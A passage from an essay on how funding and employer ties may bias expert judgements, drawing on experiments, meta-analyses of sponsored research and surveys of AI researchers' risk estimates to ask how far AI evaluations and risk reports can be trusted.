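Experts can also mislead people without making up a number. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (2025), Thaler, Toma and Wang asked 145 academic social scientists to describe the results of real policy studies to government policymakers. One study, for example, found that a redesigned court summons made defendants 6.2 percentage points more likely to appear. The social scientists chose a number and a word such as "modest" or "substantial" to describe each result, then said which they would rather send.

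About half of the researchers could earn a bonus if the policymaker guessed the size of the effect accurately. The others' chance of earning it rose with the size of the policymaker's guess, and they were told to imagine that they wanted a government grant or the policymaker's attention.

| | Paid for accuracy | Paid to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to send a word instead of a number | 13% | 41% |
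| Chose a mild word, such as "small" or "modest" | 44% | 17% |
| Chose a stronger word, such as "considerable" or "substantial" | 31% | 54% |

Most of the researchers paid to persuade would not misstate a number. Three quarters of the time, their number was no more than 10 per cent above the true one. On average, their numbers were 13 per cent larger than those of the researchers paid for accuracy. They exaggerated more when they used words, which suggested effects 49 per cent larger. They were also more likely to choose words over numbers when the true effect was small and they had more to gain from exaggerating it.

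The 66 policymakers who took part knew that some researchers had a reason to exaggerate, but not which ones. Their estimates were 22 per cent larger when the researcher was paid to persuade.

In a simpler experiment with 1,000 people online, Thaler and colleagues asked half of them to tell the other half how likely a person was to draw a red ball from a box. Half of the recipients knew exactly what the sender stood to gain, but they hardly corrected for it. They would have done better by moving their estimates against the sender's interest by 6 percentage points after reading a number and 16 points after reading a word. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a vague message from a biased adviser doesn't fool the listener on average, but these recipients were fooled.

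Some senders in the online experiment could choose between an exact number and a range 10 points wide. They chose the range 22 per cent of the time when paid for accuracy and more than half the time when paid to persuade. The appeal of words therefore seems to be largely their vagueness. If the true chance is 57 per cent, a sender can truthfully say "between 55 and 65 per cent", which suggests a slightly higher figure, whereas "60 per cent" would be false.

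Thaler and colleagues caution against concluding that researchers typically misrepresent their results. The experiment gave people an explicit reason to persuade a stranger they would never deal with again, and it didn't measure how often researchers face such a strong incentive. Its results are still a reason for readers to prefer "the model completed 12 of 40 tasks" to "the model showed limited ability", especially if the author benefits from the impression the words create.

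### When experts declare their interests

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, as experiments in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed. People generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the adviser's interest. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased, because advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned their audience, and have a reason to exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect. Yet almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observes.

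Suppose a house is worth $100,000, and an adviser who gains from a high estimate says $110,000. A buyer who doesn't know about her interest believes her, so his estimate is $10,000 too high. If she has to disclose her interest, she might say $130,000 instead. The buyer, now suspicious, subtracts $10,000, but his estimate is still $20,000 too high.

In the follow-up experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) again found that advisers inflated their recommendations more after disclosing a conflict of interest, and that people didn't discount the advice enough. The researchers still think disclosure is desirable if readers can understand it and nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

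Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments are unrealistic, because disclosure works best when the experiment makes it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers of an AI evaluation rarely have such a clear sign. For example, they can't tell from METR's disclosure about its access whether, or how far, to adjust its conclusions.

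Competition between advisers may be another safeguard when the people who rely on the advice choose the adviser. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an interest in making a particular jar seem valuable. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. These clients relied on the advice themselves, so they had good reason to prefer an honest adviser. In Gujarat, the plants chose the auditors but the regulator relied on the reports, so competition rewarded leniency. Competition between evaluators could have the same effect when an AI developer chooses its own evaluator.

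### How far the results apply to AI evaluation

AI evaluators probably have more room for bias than the experts in these experiments. The forensic psychologists used well-researched scoring tools and still gave different scores depending on who they thought had hired them. AI evaluators often have no agreed scale for judging whether a developer's evidence of safety is good enough. Their situation is closer to that of the auditors, whose cases Moore and colleagues chose because the rules were unclear. This doesn't prove that AI evaluators are biased, but any bias would be harder for others to notice.

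An AI evaluator also has few potential clients. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so it could usually bear losing one. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that offends one could lose a large part of its work. But in a small market, people can more easily remember who wrote a misleading report. Duflo and colleagues think reputation gives auditors better incentives when there are few audit firms, but they add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

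Regulators could copy parts of the Gujarat reform, such as paying evaluators from a central pool, but random assignment would be harder. A team that specialises in biological weapons can't easily replace one that tests cybersecurity, and a new evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work.

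A second team could recheck only some AI findings. If an evaluator reports that a model can write working malware, another team can repeat the test, as long as the developer provides the same model and settings. Nobody can remeasure a judgement such as "the overall risk is very low". Another team could review the same evidence and disagree, but that wouldn't show which team was wrong. The Gujarat reform is therefore a better guide to preventing invented or careless test results than to preventing a slanted overall conclusion.

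Changing who pays might not remove an evaluator's bias. The advisers in Moore's study remained biased when they were paid a flat fee, and an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still rely on it for access. Even an honest report might have little effect on the developer. The most polluting plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their power, and an AI developer has less reason to respond if a bad evaluation carries no penalty.

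The experiments give some support both to the view that AI experts soften their warnings and to the view that they exaggerate them. In Murrie's study, the experts' scores differed in the direction that suited the side paying them. The researchers in Thaler's experiment exaggerated when they had a reason to want a grant. A researcher funded by donors who fear AI could face the same pressures as one funded by a developer, although receiving a grant is not the same as being hired for one side of a trial.

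A version of Murrie's experiment would test this more directly. Researchers could give AI evaluators identical test results, telling some that the developer had commissioned the review and others that a campaigning nonprofit had. A third group, told nothing about a sponsor, would help show whether the developer's evaluators were softening their conclusions or the nonprofit's were overstating theirs. The experiment would probably understate the effect of a long relationship with a real developer, because a made-up sponsor can't withdraw access to the next model.

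## Comparisons of funded and independent research

Experiments show that an employer or client can change what an expert reports, but not how often this happens in published research. To estimate this, researchers gather many studies of one question, record who paid for each, and check whether the sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than the other studies do. Medicine suits this method because most clinical trial reports list their funding, and trials of similar treatments are fairly easy to compare. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

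A sponsor can affect which questions researchers ask, what they find, or how they word it. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to schools. It could fund studies of the chatbot's effect on algebra marks but none of its effect on pupils' loneliness. It could measure the marks after a week, before the novelty wears off. Or its researchers could call a gain of one mark "substantial". Only the last of these is clearly overstatement. But if the company funds only algebra studies, someone who reads them all will still come away with too favourable a view of the chatbot, even though every paper may be accurate.

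### Drug trials and their conclusions

Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing sponsored with other research on drugs and medical devices. It covers more than 8,000 trials. In this table, a ratio above 1 means the description fits sponsored studies more often than other studies. The range shows the values reasonably compatible with the data.

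| | Ratio | 95% range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results suggest that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of this evidence as moderate and the quality of the evidence on conclusions as low. The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

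Careless work doesn't seem to explain why sponsored studies had more favourable results. They were about as good as other studies at randomly assigning patients to treatments and tracking them afterwards, and better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). Cochrane's reviewers concluded that the biases covered by the usual checklists could not explain the favourable results. A trial can satisfy such a checklist and still make a new drug look better than it is, for instance by comparing it with too low a dose of an old one. An AI evaluator could likewise run every test correctly, but on tasks that the developer already knows its model handles safely.

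The last row of the table is the most useful for judging how experts word their findings. Outsiders rarely know what an expert privately thinks, but anyone can check whether a paper's conclusions match its results. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. The ratio doesn't show whether the mismatched conclusions favoured the sponsor, though the sponsored studies' more favourable conclusions suggest that they did. It is also based on six papers, and the top of its range is close to 1, which would mean no difference.

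Even partly independent funding may affect a study's results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. But companies may be more willing to fund a trial alone when they expect the drug to succeed.

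### Reviews of the same evidence

Review articles are a cleaner test of interpretation because their authors assess other people's studies. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 on whether passive smoking damages health. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful.

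That number is almost certainly a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of percentages. If 90 per cent of the reviews with tobacco ties had called passive smoking harmless, and 9 per cent of the others had, the odds would be 9 to 1 in the first group and about 1 to 10 in the second. The ratio of those odds would be roughly 90, although the percentage would be only ten times as high. Even so, the gap is far larger than in drug trials.

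Very few of the reviews were systematic, meaning the reviewers followed a stated method for finding and weighing studies. In the rest, reviewers had plenty of freedom to choose which studies to include and how much weight to give them. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding, so their readers couldn't allow for it.

Reports on AI risk often resemble the tobacco reviews more than they resemble trials, because they draw an overall judgement from mixed published evidence, usually without a fixed method. Their conclusions could therefore differ with funding as much as those in tobacco research did, but the resemblance doesn't show that they do. Comparing funded and independent tobacco reviews also can't separate the influence of funding from the selection of scientists, since tobacco companies had every reason to seek out those who already doubted the harm.

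### Central bankers who studied their own policy

AI developers employ many of the people who assess their models, so the closest comparison may be with economists at central banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of how well this had worked in the United States, Britain and the euro area. The table separates papers with at least one central bank author from those with none.

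| | Central bank papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak increase in economic output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Average peak increase in prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Found a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

Central bank authors also described QE more favorably in their abstracts, using more adjectives such as "sizable" and fewer such as "negligible". Fabo and colleagues still found this difference when they compared papers that reported equally large effects on output, so differences in findings do not fully explain it. The result depends on a word list they made themselves. They found no significant difference with two standard word lists, but one of those lists, designed for company reports, counts "argument" as a negative word.

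Central bankers whose estimates of the effect on output were one standard deviation higher, or about 1.2 percentage points, later rose about 0.6 of a rank further. One rank is the step from economist to senior economist. This could give a cautious employee a reason to prefer larger estimates, even if no manager asked for them.

The evidence on careers is fragile, however. It covers 33 cases and leaves out people with no recorded career update within five years. When Fabo and colleagues included these people, the link was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because many of the online CVs were out of date. They also found no link between promotion and estimates of the effect on prices. They say they have not shown that the estimates caused the promotions, since someone devoted to the bank might both favour its policies and work harder.

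The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed QE, so if staff follow their managers' views, its researchers should have found smaller benefits. Their estimates of QE's peak effect on output averaged 0.88 percentage points below those of academics, while other central banks' estimates were higher than the academics'. But only two Bundesbank papers had estimated that effect, so the result is weak evidence.

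Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that a few unusually large estimates had produced the gap. The original analysis used ordinary regression, which gives extreme values heavy weight because it squares each error. With that method, the gap in peak output effects was 0.16 percentage points for a QE programme worth 1 per cent of national income. With two methods that give extreme values less weight, the gap was 0.06 and 0.02 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Weale and Wieladek accept the findings on tone and careers.

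Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023), the original team, replied in a policy brief also called *Fifty shades of QE* that the extreme estimates deserved their full weight. Most came from papers in respected journals, they argued, and senior central bankers had cited several in speeches. They added that a scientist studying earthquakes would be foolish to play down the big ones. In their new analysis, the gap was positive across the whole range of estimates and largest near the top, but mostly not statistically significant.

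The two sides partly answer different questions. Weale and Wieladek show that a typical central bank paper may be no more optimistic than a typical academic one, while Fabo and colleagues show that the most optimistic papers came from central banks and that policymakers used them. A similar comparison of AI risk estimates should therefore look at the extremes as well as the average, because a few striking estimates may get most of the attention.

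Knowing who employs the researchers would not settle this dispute. Weale and Wieladek disclose that they wrote one of the 54 studies while working at the Bank of England. Their opponents include staff of the Slovak central bank and the European Central Bank, who published a finding that was awkward for their employers. The gap between central bankers' and academics' findings also does not show which group is wrong. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that academics may be biased towards finding no effect, although journals usually prefer papers that find one.

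### What researchers have counted in AI

Much of the comparable work on AI counts ties to industry but doesn't compare conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots and machine translation. About 28 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and was more than a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP, a leading conference in the field, where it averaged 35 per cent, compared with 18 per cent at workshops.

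Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they don't claim that these conflicts are harmful. Their method also misses conflicts, since a professor with a large Google grant and no company post counts as independent, and so does a researcher at a nonprofit whose donors fear AI. Their count therefore can't show whether safety donors encourage alarm.

Most of the papers with industry authors were collaborations, and company staff alone wrote fewer than 3 per cent of all the papers. A comparison of company and university research would therefore mostly compare mixed teams with university teams, which could hide part of any effect. In the QE research, papers written entirely by central bankers were more favourable than mixed papers in 33 of 36 comparisons, although Fabo and colleagues don't say how many of those differences could be due to chance.

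Hiscott's figure of 88 per cent for AI faculty with industry ties comes from an earlier count in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's support for health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a thought experiment about a large health policy conference in 2019 where tobacco companies pay for the event and many of its speakers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT.

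Researchers don't always disclose their ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge the company's money. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because some recipients may have published nothing relevant and others may have written several of the 472 papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found several papers in which authors declared industry funding and then stated that they had no competing interests. They blame the field's loose habits rather than dishonesty.

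Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer examples from social media on whether industry changes the findings themselves. Meta's researchers accepted a fairly weak standard of statistical evidence when they reported that Facebook benefited users' well-being. In later work with academics on the 2020 American election, people who stopped using the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. The researchers judged this result not significant after a stricter correction, though it would have passed the weaker standard. Such corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes at once, but the worry is that a company might apply them mainly to harms.

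A company can also run several studies and publish only the one it likes. Suppose it tries 20 ways to reduce hate speech, none of which works, and each trial has a 5 per cent chance of looking successful by accident. The chance that at least one will look successful is 64 per cent. If the company publishes only that one, the paper may mislead readers even if its account of the trial is accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech, and think it unlikely that the company's first attempt succeeded.

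None of these studies measures whether AI papers reach different results, or word similar results differently, depending on who paid for them. Results are hard to compare partly because AI researchers seldom estimate the same quantity. Two trials of a heart drug may both count deaths, but two papers on AI deception may use different models, tests and definitions of deception. Wording would be easier to study, since Bosten and Kleinberg have released their data so that others can compare how papers present their findings. They also suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. That would help separate influence from selection, although people may change jobs because their views have already changed.

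### Which questions companies study

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

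Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use a model. The percentages below are their counts divided by each group's total output, with credit for joint papers shared among the institutions.

| Topic | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medical uses | 1.5% | 0.6% |
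| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Factual and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. The figures support this more clearly for misinformation and medicine than for persuasion, where universities did no better. Universities devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to all these topics combined, compared with 4 per cent for companies. Companies also devoted a larger share of their output to safety and reliability overall, at 16 per cent compared with 12 per cent for universities.

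The companies' greater interest in errors fits a commercial motive. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, so a company profits from fixing the problem, whereas misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't its customers. However, the numbers are small, and the companies' share for misinformation represents only about eight papers.

Company papers also have more influence on other researchers' work. They averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. Academics may therefore neglect subjects that companies neglect, even if they take no company money.

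The count probably understates how much companies have looked into persuasion. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Some system cards discuss persuasion, but they describe the company's own product, and their brief accounts of tests are less useful to other scientists than full papers.

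Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology focused on human extinction, which they say spread from companies to universities. Commercial incentives would lead companies to avoid research that makes their products look dangerous. But a company whose staff sincerely fear catastrophe may study it anyway, and neglect medical errors because they seem minor by comparison. The count of papers can't show which explanation is right. Strauss and colleagues work for a project on AI disclosure, funded by three foundations, and they recommend more disclosure, so their own choice of topic may also reflect funding or belief.

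Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a form of topic choice they call industrial distraction, in which a company funds sound research on causes of harm other than its own products. For example, Coca-Cola supported work on exercise and obesity, and Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of how to discourage users from sharing false posts. The studies of false posts may well be useful, but they direct attention to users' behaviour and away from the platforms' design.

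### Undisclosed affiliations in a policy article

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell say that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The five included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of firms such as Databricks and Together.ai. Casper and colleagues call the undisclosed ties a failure of research ethics, and compare calls for more evidence with the tactics the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation.

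In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer stating that several authors have unlisted affiliations as well as their university posts, and that the article "solely reflects the authors' personal views". Casper and colleagues consider this inadequate because it doesn't name the companies. They have a point, since a legislator can't judge an interest without knowing what it is. An assurance that the views are personal also doesn't rule out bias, as the forensic psychologists in Murrie's experiment were sincere but still biased.

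The missing disclosures don't show that the article would have reached a different conclusion without those five authors, and the other 12 signed the same text. The article also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, which could inconvenience AI companies, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in these. They also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence-based policy as a single camp. Their criticism of the disclosure is stronger than the suggestion that industry ties explain the argument.

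### Do funders simply choose better projects?

An innocent explanation for drug companies' favourable results is that they pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. Suppose there are 100 new drugs, and 50 of them work. A public funder tests them all, and half of its trials succeed. A company runs cheap early tests, drops 30 of the drugs that don't work, and pays for trials of the other 70. If every trial gives the right answer, 71 per cent of the company's will succeed. This selection alone makes the company's success rate 1.43 times the public funder's, a larger gap than the one in the Cochrane review.

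The quality of the projects that sponsors choose to fund can't easily explain why conclusions match results less often in sponsored studies. A better drug should produce better results, but an honest author's conclusions would still match them. Project quality also can't easily explain the differences among the reviews of passive smoking, because the reviewers all had the same published research to draw on.

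Fabo and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation for QE. Central bank and academic papers were of similar quality, judging by where they had appeared, and the gap barely changed when the comparison covered only published papers. To check whether central bankers had chosen to study the more successful rounds of QE, Fabo and colleagues compared papers on the same programme. The central bank papers were still more favourable, but fewer of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers had no evidence on whether economists who believe in government intervention are more likely to join central banks.

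Funders may also choose projects that are different rather than better, as in the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. Drug companies, for example, supported heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. The researchers didn't have to change their minds, so asking them whether the money had affected their work would not have revealed this selection.

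Companies may lead on AI alignment research simply because they are better placed to do it, as few universities can afford to train the largest models. But that doesn't explain why companies don't also lead on research into misinformation and medical uses, since they hold most of the data on how people use these models. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid these subjects partly because a detailed record of harm could be used against them in court. A company that avoids a subject for that reason hasn't softened any conclusion, but the public still learns less about the risk.

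## What AI experts say in surveys, by employer

Asking people at AI developers, universities, government bodies and nonprofits the same question about AI risk would show whether their views differ by employer, though not why. Published papers are harder to compare because they rarely measure the same thing. But the headline results of the best-known surveys combine everyone's answers. The clearest comparison of employers comes from a survey about worries, which didn't collect probability estimates.

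### Company and university researchers

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sent a survey by email in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the share who started the survey; 5.3 per cent finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, of whom 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations and 23 per cent in industry or the public sector.

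Researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They may have been softening their views, or they may sincerely believe the risks are modest. Employer made little difference on a question where companies have an obvious commercial interest. About 43 per cent of industry researchers said that AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47 per cent of academics, a difference that O'Donovan and colleagues did not consider significant.

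They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into 51 categories. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7 per cent versus 4) and the effect on jobs (9 versus 7), and less likely to name environmental damage (almost none versus 2 per cent). With so many categories, two or three would probably differ by chance at the usual threshold for significance. Chance could explain the result for jobs, but not those for hype and the environment, which were far stronger than the threshold requires.

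Researchers' answers differed more by their beliefs about the technology than by their employer. Among those who don't think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 10 per cent were most worried about hype, compared with 2 per cent of those who think it is.

Only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its future. The comparison by employer doesn't include this figure, and a difference would have been hard to detect. At most 23 per cent of respondents worked for companies, since the rest were at universities, and 3 per cent of that group would be about 30 people. The company group also isn't limited to firms that train the most capable models, and the survey doesn't treat nonprofits as a separate group.

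### Estimates that combine all employers

AI Impacts, a research organisation whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the next survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

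| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | About 15% | 10% |
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
| Average estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled while the average rose by only about two points. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 5 or 10, so a modest shift in opinion can change the median a lot.

These estimates combine all respondents, so they can't show whether company staff gave lower answers. Even a large difference could barely change the average. Suppose company staff make up 5 per cent of a sample in which everyone privately puts the risk at 10 per cent. If all the company staff reported half that figure, the average would fall only to 9.75 per cent.

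According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws names. The survey is therefore least informative about these researchers, whose independence critics question most often.

Interviews with insiders can't fill this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of videos by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which 12 current and former employees of three AI developers discuss the dangers of AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 per cent. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges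 that they are not representative. Those who agreed to take part mainly had something to say, and many belonged to safety teams.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers directly invited 826 people, some of them suggested by other participants, and 163 of these (20 per cent) completed the survey. The other 109 or so came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks.

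These experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. For 18 of 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent if governments and companies took no new precautions. "Catastrophe" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than human extinction, so these estimates can't be compared directly with those from AI Impacts.

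Saeri and colleagues don't compare employers in their main results. A comparison would be especially useful for their question about responsibility, because the experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to AI developers and to governments and regulators. If company staff and government officials tended to assign it to each other, that would suggest institutional bias. The researchers have made their data public, so others may be able to check.

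The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, compares people by forecasting skill. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, gives separate forecasts for experts and for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. It groups experts at AI developers with those at campaigning nonprofits, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts' forecasts differ by employer.

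### How wording changes the answers

Small changes to a survey question can shift the answers more than respondents' employers plausibly could. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2098. The questions sound almost the same, and AI Impacts says the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the previous survey. Many researchers probably don't have a firm date in mind before they are asked.

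Critics say AI Impacts' questions also steer people towards alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, said he had declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

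Some of these critics suspect that funding influenced the questions. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. The people running the survey therefore have a conflict of interest, which could affect the results even if every respondent were independent.

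Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She added that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. She later wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was.

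Her reply to Scientific American explains why she asks about extinction, but it doesn't show that asking leaves the estimates unchanged. AI Impacts used three versions of the question in 2024, and the average across all three (18.2 per cent) was almost the same as for the general version (18.3 per cent). But all three asked about the same terrible outcome, so comparing them can't show whether raising it at all makes people more pessimistic.

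O'Donovan and colleagues avoided this problem by letting researchers name any worry they liked. Three per cent named existential risk, but the other 97 per cent don't necessarily consider it negligible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could still be most worried about misinformation, which is already happening.

Even careful researchers can misreport what a survey question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario itself, and corrected its report after a reader objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ a lot, because a member who thinks rapid progress is unlikely may still expect some colleagues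 to say it happened.

Question wording is a bigger problem for comparisons between surveys than for comparisons within one. A leading question may raise everyone's estimates, but it won't by itself explain why company staff answer differently from academics in the same survey. If one survey mostly reaches company staff and another mostly reaches academics, the gap between their answers could come entirely from differences in wording.

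### What anonymity can and can't remove

An employee who fears her manager can answer an anonymous survey honestly only if she trusts it to hide her identity. In a small team, her job title and country might be enough to identify her. One solution is to randomize some of the answers. Suppose each of 100 employees secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads say "yes", and the rest say truthfully whether they think their company understates a risk. If 60 say "yes", about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other 10 or so are about 20 per cent of the 50 who answered truthfully, and nobody can tell who they are.

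A survey can also be only partly anonymous. Saeri and colleagues removed names from the experts' answers, but many participants agreed to be named as co-authors or in the acknowledgements. Their employers can therefore learn that they took part, but not what they said.

Anonymity doesn't remove sincere bias, like that of the forensic psychologists in Murrie's experiment. It also doesn't remove selection effects, because a company that hires optimists will have optimistic staff whether or not they give their names.

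Anonymity doesn't remove the wish to influence the public. Researchers know that a high or low average estimate of AI risk will make headlines, so those who want stricter rules on AI have a reason to answer high, and those who want looser rules have a reason to answer low. They can shade their answers without personal consequences because nobody will hold them to the numbers they gave. Anonymity is therefore better at uncovering views that people are afraid to express than at preventing overstatement.

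The last problem is who chooses to respond. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are worried about AI and 700 are not. If 20 per cent of the worried researchers reply but only 6 per cent of the others do, there will be 60 replies from worried researchers and 42 from the rest. Worried researchers will then make up 59 per cent of respondents, but only 30 per cent of those surveyed.

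A reader commenting on Grace's (2024) post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that junior people and those eager to be heard were more likely to reply. None of this shows which way the results are skewed, and company staff could be more or less willing to respond than academics.

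How people enter a survey sample can greatly affect its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Changes to the question or two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

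Researchers could compare anonymous answers with signed ones to test whether fear leads people to give lower estimates of risk. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* looked for this pattern and didn't find it, noting that three earlier anonymous surveys had given notably lower estimates than that survey. This is weak evidence because the surveys questioned different people. A better test would ask a randomly chosen half of one company's staff to sign their answers, though those with the most to lose might refuse.

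### Eight weeks of argument

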